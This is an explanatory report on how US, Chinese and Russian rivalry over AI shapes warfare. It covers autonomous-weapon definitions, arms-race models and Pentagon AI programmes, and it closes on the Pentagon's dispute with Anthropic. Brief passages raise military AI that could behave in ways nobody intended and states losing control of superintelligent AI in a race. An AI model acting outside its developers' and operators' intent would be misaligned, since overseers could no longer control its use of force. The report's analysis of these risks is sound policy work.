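# How competition among the United States, China and Russia over digital technology and AI shapes warfare

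## What are the United States, China and Russia competing over?

The United States, China and Russia are competing for the lead in digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI), and for the military and economic strength each expects that lead to bring. Their contest is part of what strategists call great-power competition, the sustained rivalry among the strongest states for military, economic and political advantage. In *Major Findings on Great Power Competition at Mid-Decade* (NDU Press), researchers at the US National Defense University define a great power as a state that has unusual capabilities, uses them to pursue interests far beyond its own neighbourhood, and is treated accordingly by other states. They count three at present. Competition need not mean war. *State of Play* (2026), a security briefing from The Soufan Center, places it on a range from cooperation to confrontation.

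The United States built much of the international order that followed the Second World War, though the National Defense University researchers see the second Trump administration as unwilling to keep supporting it. China wants to change that order in its own favour and give developing countries more weight. Russia wants other states to recognise its sphere of influence across Eurasia. The three compete over technology because their leaders expect innovation and advanced manufacturing to decide much of a state's power in the coming decades. Lynch (2026), in *Strategic Assessment 2025*, predicts that the state that dominates AI, robotics and a few other new industries will gain the material means to become the leading world power. Governments are acting on that prediction, though nobody can test it yet.

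### The technologies

Information and communications technologies (ICTs) are computers, networks, software, satellites and the data they carry. UN diplomats use the term in talks on cyber security. Armed forces have relied on ICTs for decades to pass orders, guide missiles and watch enemy movements. AI is software that performs tasks for which people would need perception, language or judgement. Most current AI systems learn these abilities from large amounts of data, without a programmer writing out the rules. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as the newest from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A single frontier model can write computer code, summarise reports and draft a plan.

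Frontier models mostly do not steer weapons. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on defence policy at the Pentagon, explain in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that software on board a weapon has to be narrow and well bounded. They see no clear benefit yet from putting a large language model there, and say it would require much more testing. A country could therefore lead in frontier models and still trail in drones.

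General-purpose models are more useful to the people who plan and direct operations. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets, plans or actions for a person to approve. US Central Command used one, the Maven Smart System, during Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. Such software can influence who is attacked without being a weapon. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) bases the legal distinction on the use of force: a decision-support system informs the decision to attack, while an autonomous weapon engages the target itself and is therefore subject to the law on weapons.

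### Who picks the target?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American armed forces, uses a similar definition. (The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) Such weapons predate modern AI. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships from missiles, entered service in 1980 and finds, tracks and fires at incoming threats without operator input during the engagement.

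A loitering munition is a drone that flies over an area until it has a target, then dives into it and explodes. Versions of it cover the whole range of autonomy, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives examples of each.

A person picks the target for the American Switchblade 600. Operators largely piloted earlier versions, giving up control only for the final dive, when the munition could keep chasing the target even if the data link failed. The Pentagon calls this type of weapon semi-autonomous.

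The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself and coordinate with other drones in a swarm, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve the target. Specialists say a human is "in the loop" when the weapon waits for a person's approval before attacking, and "on the loop" when it attacks unless somebody stops it.

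Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy has been able to select enemy radars as targets by detecting their emissions, then destroy them. Russia's V2U, which its forces deployed in February 2025, reportedly uses AI to choose and attack targets even when jamming has cut the link to its operator. The reports of the V2U's autonomy come from the intelligence service of Ukraine, a party to the war.

The Altius is hard to classify because it could plausibly carry out an attack alone, but its users have so far chosen not to let it. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category depends on how commanders intend to use a weapon. Diplomats in Geneva focused on capability instead. In September 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a text that describes lethal autonomous weapons, as The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*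 (2026). According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the adoption that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a drone able to finish an attack alone would count as an autonomous weapon even if its operators approve every strike.

"Picking" a target needs a definition too. A commander who sends a drone against one particular column of tanks has picked the target, while one who sends it to destroy any tank it finds in a valley has left the choice to the machine. The Pentagon and the Geneva chair agree on this distinction, but it can be hard to apply in combat. Just Security's analysis describes a swarm launched against a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the commander's original choice still covers each attack.

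American policy does not require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often assume it does. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) calls the requirement a myth. The Defense Department's directive requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase Washington has deliberately left open. Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, except for certain defensive and non-lethal uses. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals for urgent military need.

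### New forms of warfare

These technologies have changed several parts of warfare. In targeting and command, AI helps staffs sift drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals, and give commanders options sooner. On the battlefield, armies use large numbers of drones, some of them autonomous, to find and strike targets and to exhaust defences that cost far more than the drones. Cyber operations break into an opponent's computers and networks to steal information or disrupt the services that run on them. Influence operations use propaganda, forgeries and manipulated social media to try to shape what people believe, including an enemy's soldiers or voters.

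Cyber and influence operations also take place in peacetime. The National Defense University researchers judge that the United States is at a disadvantage in both, because its rivals can exploit the openness of American society. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expects a period of what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI drives sensing, command and weapons. Russian doctrine has long combined technical attacks on networks with psychological influence, under the name "information confrontation".

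### How the rivalry took its present form

Rivalry among the three never wholly stopped after the Cold War, but it took its present shape between 2014 and 2018. In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced an innovation drive that became known as the Third Offset strategy. The Pentagon had twice before used technology to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces, with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. By 2014 Chinese and Russian missiles and air defences threatened American forces near those countries. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, wanted to use AI and autonomy to restore the American advantage, above all by teaming people with machines. The Pentagon gradually dropped the name after the Obama administration left office in January 2017 but kept most of the ideas.

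In 2015 China published Made in China 2025, a programme to dominate ten key technologies. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also drew on military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of moving technology, people and money between the civilian economy and the armed forces.

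On 1 September 2017, President Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world. Western officials and journalists have repeated the remark ever since, usually without mentioning that Putin also said nobody should hold a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came to lead.

Lynch notes that Washington first formally acknowledged the turn to rivalry in its National Security Strategy of December 2017. In the National Defense Strategy of January 2018, the Pentagon under Defense Secretary James Mattis declared that competition between states had replaced terrorism as its primary concern. It listed AI, autonomy and robotics among the technologies that would help it win future wars, and warned that many of the advances would come from the commercial sector, where rivals could get them too.

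### Three unequal competitors

The United States and China are competing for the lead, while Russia takes part on different terms. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives counts of "notable" AI models, a broader group than frontier models but the closest thing to a national tally. Declared aims are harder to compare. *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a student research project at the University of Pennsylvania (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), describes the Pentagon's approach as "AI-first". In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

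| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 50 notable models in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count | 30 notable models in 2025, double the year before | Far behind both |
| Chips | Leads in advanced chips and restricts their export | Lacks access to the most advanced chips; expanding its own production | Depends heavily on imports, under Western sanctions |
| Manufacturing | Strong in advanced technology; the government faults contractors for slow deliveries | Close to a third of world output, according to Lynch; largest shipbuilder | War in Ukraine exposed deep weaknesses in its arms industry |
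| Combat experience | Many wars, including the 2026 campaign against Iran | No war since 1979 | Full-scale war in Ukraine since 2022 |
| Declared aims | An "AI-first" military and global leadership in AI | World leadership in AI by 2030; a fully modernised military by 2035 | Great-power standing and control of its own information space |

The United States has a narrow lead over China in AI models. In March 2026 the best American model scored 2.7% above the best Chinese one on Arena, a website where users compare models' answers and vote for the one they prefer, according to Fudan University, citing the Stanford survey. That figure changes with each new release. The gap in private investment is much larger. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web (2026). These sums leave out Chinese state spending, so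 they overstate the gap in total spending.

China's great advantage is manufacturing. According to some US estimates from 2022, it was acquiring advanced weapons and equipment five to six times faster than the United States. It also leads in batteries and 5G networks, both useful in drone warfare. But its military, the PLA, lacks experience, and Grantland and colleagues point out that its drone swarms have never been used in combat. Analysts at the Soufan Center add that American forces have a large store of data from real operations for training AI, and that Beijing hopes AI in its command structures will make up for some of its inexperience.

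Russia is well behind in AI but remains extremely dangerous. The National Defense University researchers conclude that the Ukraine war and Putin's economic controls have essentially removed it from the contest in technology and advanced manufacturing. But the war has also given Russian forces years of practice with drones and jamming against a capable opponent, which Chinese forces have not had. Russia and the United States have the two largest nuclear arsenals, though China has roughly doubled its stock of warheads since 2020.

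China and Russia work together against American power, with Russia increasingly the junior partner. The United States and China are rivals, but they trade with each other far more than Washington and Moscow ever did in the Cold War. Each controls something the other needs. The United States limits China's access to advanced chips, and China has a near monopoly on rare earths, the metals used in almost all electronics.

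### Private firms at the centre

Governments developed the first nuclear weapons in secret programmes, with almost no civilian market for the technology, but companies train most of the leading AI models, chiefly for civilian customers. Lynch contrasts an American system in which the market drives innovation with a Chinese one in which the state directs it, but private firms matter in both. Grantland and colleagues trace much of the drone war in Ukraine to inexpensive commercial aircraft and open-source software that both sides can obtain.

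A military that buys AI from a company also has to deal with the company's views. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly clashed over the use of Anthropic's model Claude, in part over fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Kahn attribute part of the dispute to the Pentagon and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, using different definitions. Commercial secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to reproduce a company's work or check its safety claims. According to Fudan University, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

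## How does rivalry over a technology become an arms build-up?

Two states can arm against each other for years even if neither wants a war. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The American political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), traced the problem to the lack of any authority that could make and enforce laws between states. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states can seldom protect themselves so harmlessly. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its sea lanes open, but any such navy could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built a large fleet of its own, British ministers saw it as a weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis thinks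 they were right about the fleet but often overlooked how their own navy looked to Germany.

The dilemma persists even when governments have good intentions. A government that trusts its rival's leaders today still has to consider who might be in power there in ten years, because current leaders cannot bind their successors.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends mainly on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether offensive arms look different from defensive ones.

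One way to judge whether attack or defense has the advantage is by how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If fifty cents is enough and one side adds $100 million of arms, the other restores its security with $50 million, the first answers with $25 million, and the increases soon die away. If it takes $1.50, the responses grow to $150 million, then $225 million, and so on. Jervis also asks whether a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has, but that affects the danger of a crisis more than the pace of arming.

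Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage, and they can be badly wrong. Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century convinced European governments that attack would win the next war too. Before 1914 they kept large military budgets and raised them sharply in response to one another. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

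If offensive and defensive arms look different, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, and it gets some warning when one of them prepares to attack. Fortresses are the clearest example of a defensive arm because they cannot cross a border. Most weapons are more ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles, for example, seem purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds.

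| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely, and states have reason to strike first | The dilemma remains, but states may find force levels that suit both |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; deployments give warning | Doubly stable |

Most military AI is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Software that recognises a tank in drone video is as useful to an invader as to the army trying to stop one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in cyber security, tools that find flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Hardware is sometimes easier to classify. A short-range interceptor threatens a neighbour less than a drone that can fly 1,000 kilometres, even if the two run similar software.

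Civilian and military uses of AI are also hard to separate, as Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman discuss in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Jervis observed that new transport links alarm other states more when they have no commercial value, because then only an army could want them. Data centres usually have commercial value, so other states can infer little about a government's military plans from their construction.

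It is much less clear whether AI favours attack or defence. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), current evidence may favour defence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite analysts who fear that AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear deterrence rests, but also the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts. Even within cyber conflict, a single balance probably cannot be defined, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), because the term can refer to damage, difficulty or the temptation to attack. A government that cannot tell which side has the advantage will probably prepare for the worse case, in which the attacker does.

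### Richardson's equations

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, put this exchange of reactions into mathematics decades before Jervis wrote. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the place of Richardson's two equations in the study of arms races with that of supply and demand in economics. In one common notation they are:

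dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here x and y are the levels of arms of two countries, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. Each rate has three parts:

- **Reaction (ay and bx).** A country arms faster the more its rival has. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each side reacts.
- **Fatigue (mx and ny).** The more arms a country already has, the more their cost slows further growth.
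- **Grievance (g and h).** Hostility or ambition leads a country to arm even if its rival has nothing.

The two countries' arsenals settle at a steady level if the product of their fatigue coefficients, mn, exceeds the product of their reaction coefficients, ab. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret this as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear. If ab exceeds mn, both arsenals grow without limit.

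Suppose the two countries are identical, with m = n = 1 and g = h = 10. Their arms stop growing when each has 10/(1 − a). The table also includes a case in which the grievances are twice as large.

| Reaction strength (a = b) | Arms of each side, grievances of 10 | Arms of each side, grievances of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.1 | Never settles | Never settles |

How strongly each side reacts to the other's arms matters more than their grievances. Doubling the grievances doubles the final level of arms, while raising the reaction strength from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by five. If the reaction strength is above 1, there is no final level. Both sides would keep building even if they dropped every grievance, because each would still be reacting to the arms the other already had.

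Because the condition depends on the product of a and b, one calm country can stabilise a nervous one. If a is 1.5 and b is 0.5, the nervous country settles at 100 and the calm one at 60. But it is hard to tell early on whether a build-up will level off. After two units of time, two countries that started from nothing would have about 18 each with a reaction strength of 0.9, where the build-up levels off, and about 22 each with 1.1, where it does not.

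Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if each pair would be stable alone. If two countries react to each other with a strength of 0.6, their arms settle at 25 each. If a third country behaves the same way, each reacts to two rivals with a total strength of 1.2, and the arms of all three grow without limit. This is one reason to be careful with accounts of the present rivalry that leave out Russia.

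Slow decisions can have a similar effect. Faria and Martynyuk add a delay to the model, since intelligence work, parliamentary debates and factory construction all take time. Each side then acts on out-of-date figures. Past a certain delay, the two sides overshoot and correct in growing swings, even if mn is greater than ab. In the symmetric case, their formula gives a limit of about 1.05 units of time for a reaction strength of 0.5 and 0.83 for 0.9. The unit is arbitrary, but the limit gets shorter as states react more strongly.

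The model has serious limits. Nobody in it makes a decision, and Richardson himself said it described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". It also doesn't specify what x and y measure. Researchers often use military budgets, but Smith points out that countries differ in how much capability they get for their money. Budgets are an even worse measure of AI capability, because a copied AI model may cost its new owner very little.

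Richardson found support for his equations in the growth of European military spending from 1908 to 1914, but later studies have found only limited evidence for them. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit the equations from 1962 to 1997, but stopped fitting at about the time both became nuclear powers. The equations are more useful for understanding why a build-up might level off than for predicting whether the present one will.

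### What is a lead worth?

Game theory models the choices that Richardson left out. Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to build a new weapon or hold back, without knowing the other's decision. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, and B's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3 | 1 |
| **A builds** | 4 or 2.5, depending on what a lead is worth | 2 |

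If a state gets 4 for building alone, A does better by building no matter what B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Jervis notes that restraint is possible even here if the two expect to play repeatedly, because each then has future cooperation to lose.

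If A's payoff from building alone is only 2.5, A prefers to hold back as long as B does. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual building, because neither side wants to be the only one without the weapon. Jervis calls this game the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

The difficulty in a Stag Hunt is trust. If p is the chance that B will restrain, restraint is worth 1 + 2p to A on average and building is worth 2 + 0.5p, so A should restrain only if p is above two-thirds. A country that can safely fall behind for a while needs less trust. If restraining while B builds were worth 1.8 to A instead of 1, a chance of about 29% would be enough. Jervis makes the same point without numbers, arguing that states that can survive being cheated do not have to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger.

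The two games differ only in the value of a lead, which governments have to estimate. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters were almost certain that a Soviet lead would bring catastrophe, so the two camps were in effect playing different games. Rendall and colleagues report President Donald Trump's view of the present contest as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes that will see little point in restraint.

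Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find the same pattern in a more detailed game. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, or to pause. A mutual pause becomes stable more easily when the winner's advantage is smaller, though the result also depends on how much both states fear losing control of the technology. Racing is most tempting when the competitors are nearly level, and the American lead over China in AI models is narrow. Roussel and colleagues add that states decide based on their perception of the stakes. A government that overestimates the value of winning could therefore start a race that the real stakes did not justify.

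### Why software encourages worst-case assumptions

Jervis took some comfort from how long it takes to build weapons, because an aggressor has to develop and deploy them before it can attack, and its neighbours can use that time to respond. With software, neighbours can see less of the preparation and have less time to respond.

Governments can count missiles and aircraft by satellite, but AI is much harder to assess. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, would look the same from the outside if its operators stopped approving its targets. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of what AI can do as imprecise and frequently wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead.

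Because AI models can be copied, a rival's strength is even harder to estimate. An armed force with a working model can run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas a navy has to build each additional submarine, so the country behind fears a sudden jump in its rival's strength. The country ahead fears that theft will shorten its lead, and some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage temporary.

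A software update could change the capabilities of a whole fleet of drones overnight. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that strong feedback loops in AI, in which each advance speeds up the next, could rapidly alter the balance of power between states. Rendall and colleagues take that prospect seriously, but they also cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. This is a good reason to doubt that a new model could transform an army in a week, but it applies less to cyber operations, which need little new equipment.

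A planner who cannot measure a rival's capability, and expects little warning if it changes, has good reason to assume the worst. This corresponds to a higher a or b in Richardson's equations, and to less confidence in the Stag Hunt that the other side is holding back.

### Other reasons why states arm

All these models assume that states arm because their rivals do. Some scholars reject this assumption. Senghaas, quoted by Smith, called the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and looked for the causes inside each country. Politicians may want to look strong or bring factories to their districts, and armed services defend their budgets.

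Firms also have interests in this rivalry. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He may be right, but Meta stands to gain from such actions, which is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

Sometimes a state arms because it wants to expand. In the 1930s Britain and France worried that a strong reaction to German rearmament would create an unnecessary conflict. They also expected defenders to have the advantage in any future war, so they felt safe responding mildly. Jervis argues that both sides could easily have felt secure behind their fortifications if Germany had been content with its borders. But it was not, and British and French restraint did not satisfy it.

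In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser asks whether a build-up is a state's best way to protect its security and other vital interests. If it is, restraint would leave the state worse off, but if domestic interests are behind the build-up, the state could stop without becoming less safe.

Spending totals alone don't show whether two countries are arming in response to each other. Smith points out that both countries' budgets could grow steadily because of mutual reaction, domestic lobbies or a threat from a third country. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* likewise distinguishes a reciprocal race from parallel modernisation, in which each state would have bought much the same things anyway. The history of the present rivalry supports both interpretations. The Pentagon's 2014 innovation drive was partly a response to Chinese and Russian missiles, but China would probably have wanted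 a strong AI industry even without an American rival.

The timing and details of military programmes are better evidence of what causes a build-up. If states are reacting to each other, new programmes should follow news of particular programmes on the other side, aim to counter them, and slow down when the rival does. If domestic politics is the main cause, spending should follow elections and budget disputes, and projects should survive after the threat that justified them has gone. If firms are behind the build-up, armies should buy what companies already sell, even if commanders asked for something else.

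An expansionist state is likely to keep adding forces well beyond what it needs for defence, and to refuse agreements that would make it safe. The British prime minister Neville Chamberlain applied a version of this test in January 1939. When Mussolini told him that Hitler was arming for defence, Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms.

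Chamberlain's suspicion was correct, but Jervis warns that such inferences often go wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look to others. When attack has the advantage, even peaceful states buy offensive weapons. A build-up can also have several causes at once, as when a company uses a real threat as its best sales argument. Internal records would help most in identifying the causes, since they show what officials knew about a rival and when, but governments usually keep them closed for decades.

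## What is the United States building, and why so fast?

American military staffs already use AI to find targets and plan strikes on a large scale, but the armed forces have few of the cheap autonomous drones that the Pentagon has wanted for years. The main targeting programme, Project Maven, began in 2017, and the best-known drone programme, Replicator, began in 2023. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 is meant to speed up both kinds of work.

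### Project Maven and Replicator

The Pentagon started Project Maven to sort through drone video with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Google worked on it but decided not to renew its contract after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. The version now in use, the Maven Smart System, comes from the American software company Palantir.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has a stake in the Maven programme. According to the official, computer vision raised the number of targets that staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and the number rose to 5,000 after Maven gained access to Anthropic's model Claude. The figures don't measure whether staff chose the right targets.

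Replicator went less well. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, promised several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, each cheap enough to lose in combat. She presented them as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. By the deadline in August 2025 the programme had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which are not autonomous weapons because operators pick their targets. Switchblades cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

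Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason for the shortfall. Hicks had given the programme no budget of its own, hoping to avoid new bureaucracy. So the money came from the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the drones, and two separate offices then managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition.

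### The memorandum of January 2026

In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum signed on 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and chose seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to show how (Department of War, 2026).

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology firms find, test and expand new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
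| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better simulations of war against opponents who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
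| GenAI.mil | Administration | Give three million staff access to leading AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Develop a standard way to build AI agents for office work |

The aim of Project Grant is hard to determine from the unclassified text. Agent Network's aim is much clearer, and it probably matters most for the use of force because it involves the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

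Each project has a single leader and had six months to produce a first demonstration. The services, commands and agencies each had 30 days to name at least three more projects of their own. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office ranks these by speed and impact.

Hegseth also required the department to give troops the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and to treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. That leaves little time to learn how a new model behaves in military work. On 1 May 2026 the department raised the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. According to War on the Rocks, a defence analysis site, it did not expand its evaluation infrastructure, workforce or legal capacity to match.

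A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. It can presumably waive most of the department's own rules, but it cannot waive field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions, because Congress requires them.

Every new contract for AI services must also allow "any lawful use" of the product. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to add the clause.

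The most quoted sentence in the memorandum is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was accepting that some military AI would behave in ways nobody wanted. He may instead have meant agreement between offices, which officials also call "alignment", since the sentence comes in a passage about adoption rates and cycle times. The memorandum does not define the word. Under either meaning, Hegseth offers no evidence that moving too slowly is the greater risk. That could be true for a program that summarises reports but false for one that proposes targets.

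### Reasons for the hurry

Hegseth writes of an "AI arms race", but his memorandum does not mention China, Russia or any particular foreign weapon. He attributes the race to "the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in the United States. The 30-day rule also depends on when American companies release models, not on what China or Russia does. The US military seems to be trying to keep up with its own suppliers more than reacting to a rival's programme.

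Steckler says that competition with China and the war in Ukraine have increased the political will to adopt new technology quickly. Congress has passed parts of two bills to simplify military purchasing.

Even without a race, the United States would have a good argument for moving fast, because armies need a long time to absorb new equipment and a war may not give them that time. The United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023. The first aircraft arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently, even though the F-16 was a proven design and Ukraine was fighting for its survival. Autonomous drones would require more changes than a new fighter, including new tactics, training and supply chains.

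President Donald Trump endorsed the same priorities on 5 June 2026 in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers both the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

### Money and equipment

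Total US defence appropriations reached about $1 trillion in fiscal year 2026, the highest on record. Trump requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, though Congress decides the final amount. These totals cover all defence spending, including salaries and submarines, and the January memorandum contains no figure for AI. Hegseth planned to fund the strategy from the services' existing AI programmes, extra money in the One Big Beautiful Bill and a reserve for urgent projects.

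Venture capitalists have also increased their investment in defence technology, to nearly $50 billion in 2025 from $7 billion a year a decade earlier.

The department launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, a month before the strategy, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The platform is open to all three million military and civilian personnel, but that figure doesn't measure how many use it or whether it improves their work. Maven has had a more visible effect, especially in the air campaign against Iran.

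The Pentagon's best recent result with drones came from SpektreWorks, a company that may have as few as 15 employees. In summer 2025 it won a $30 million contract to build LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using LUCAS in combat less than a year later. Nobody outside the programme knows how many of the drones SpektreWorks could build in a long war.

Hegseth has also reorganised the offices responsible for drones. In July 2026 he ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The more ambitious Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced in September, is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters with some of the powers of a separate armed service.

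The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation. The plan addresses one of Replicator's main weaknesses, the division of responsibility among the services, but it cannot by itself produce more drones.

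### The rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is one of the few Biden-era AI policies that the Trump administration has kept. It allows autonomous weapons if they meet its standard of human judgment and, in most cases, pass senior review. On Just Security's reading, the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon has never directly said so. Some projects may eventually produce such a weapon, including Project Whiplash, which aims to build armed autonomous jet skis.

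Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The deadline passed in early September 2026 with no public sign of a new text, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

The update could matter even if it doesn't change the approval process. The directive applies to weapon systems, while projects such as Agent Network use AI in the planning before a weapon is launched. According to Just Security's analysis, it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation would fall under the current definitions. If an agent chooses the targets and a person approves a long list of them, the weapon itself may count as only semi-autonomous, and the directive would then impose few checks on the agent that did most of the choosing.

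### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" clause led to a conflict with Anthropic within weeks. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept the clause, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

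On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon more typically gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

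Hegseth justified the clause in January by saying that the department needs models without "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". There is a serious democratic argument for this position, because voters choose the government and Congress writes the laws of war into American statute, while nobody elected the managers of an AI company. Commanders also need to know before an operation which tools will be available.

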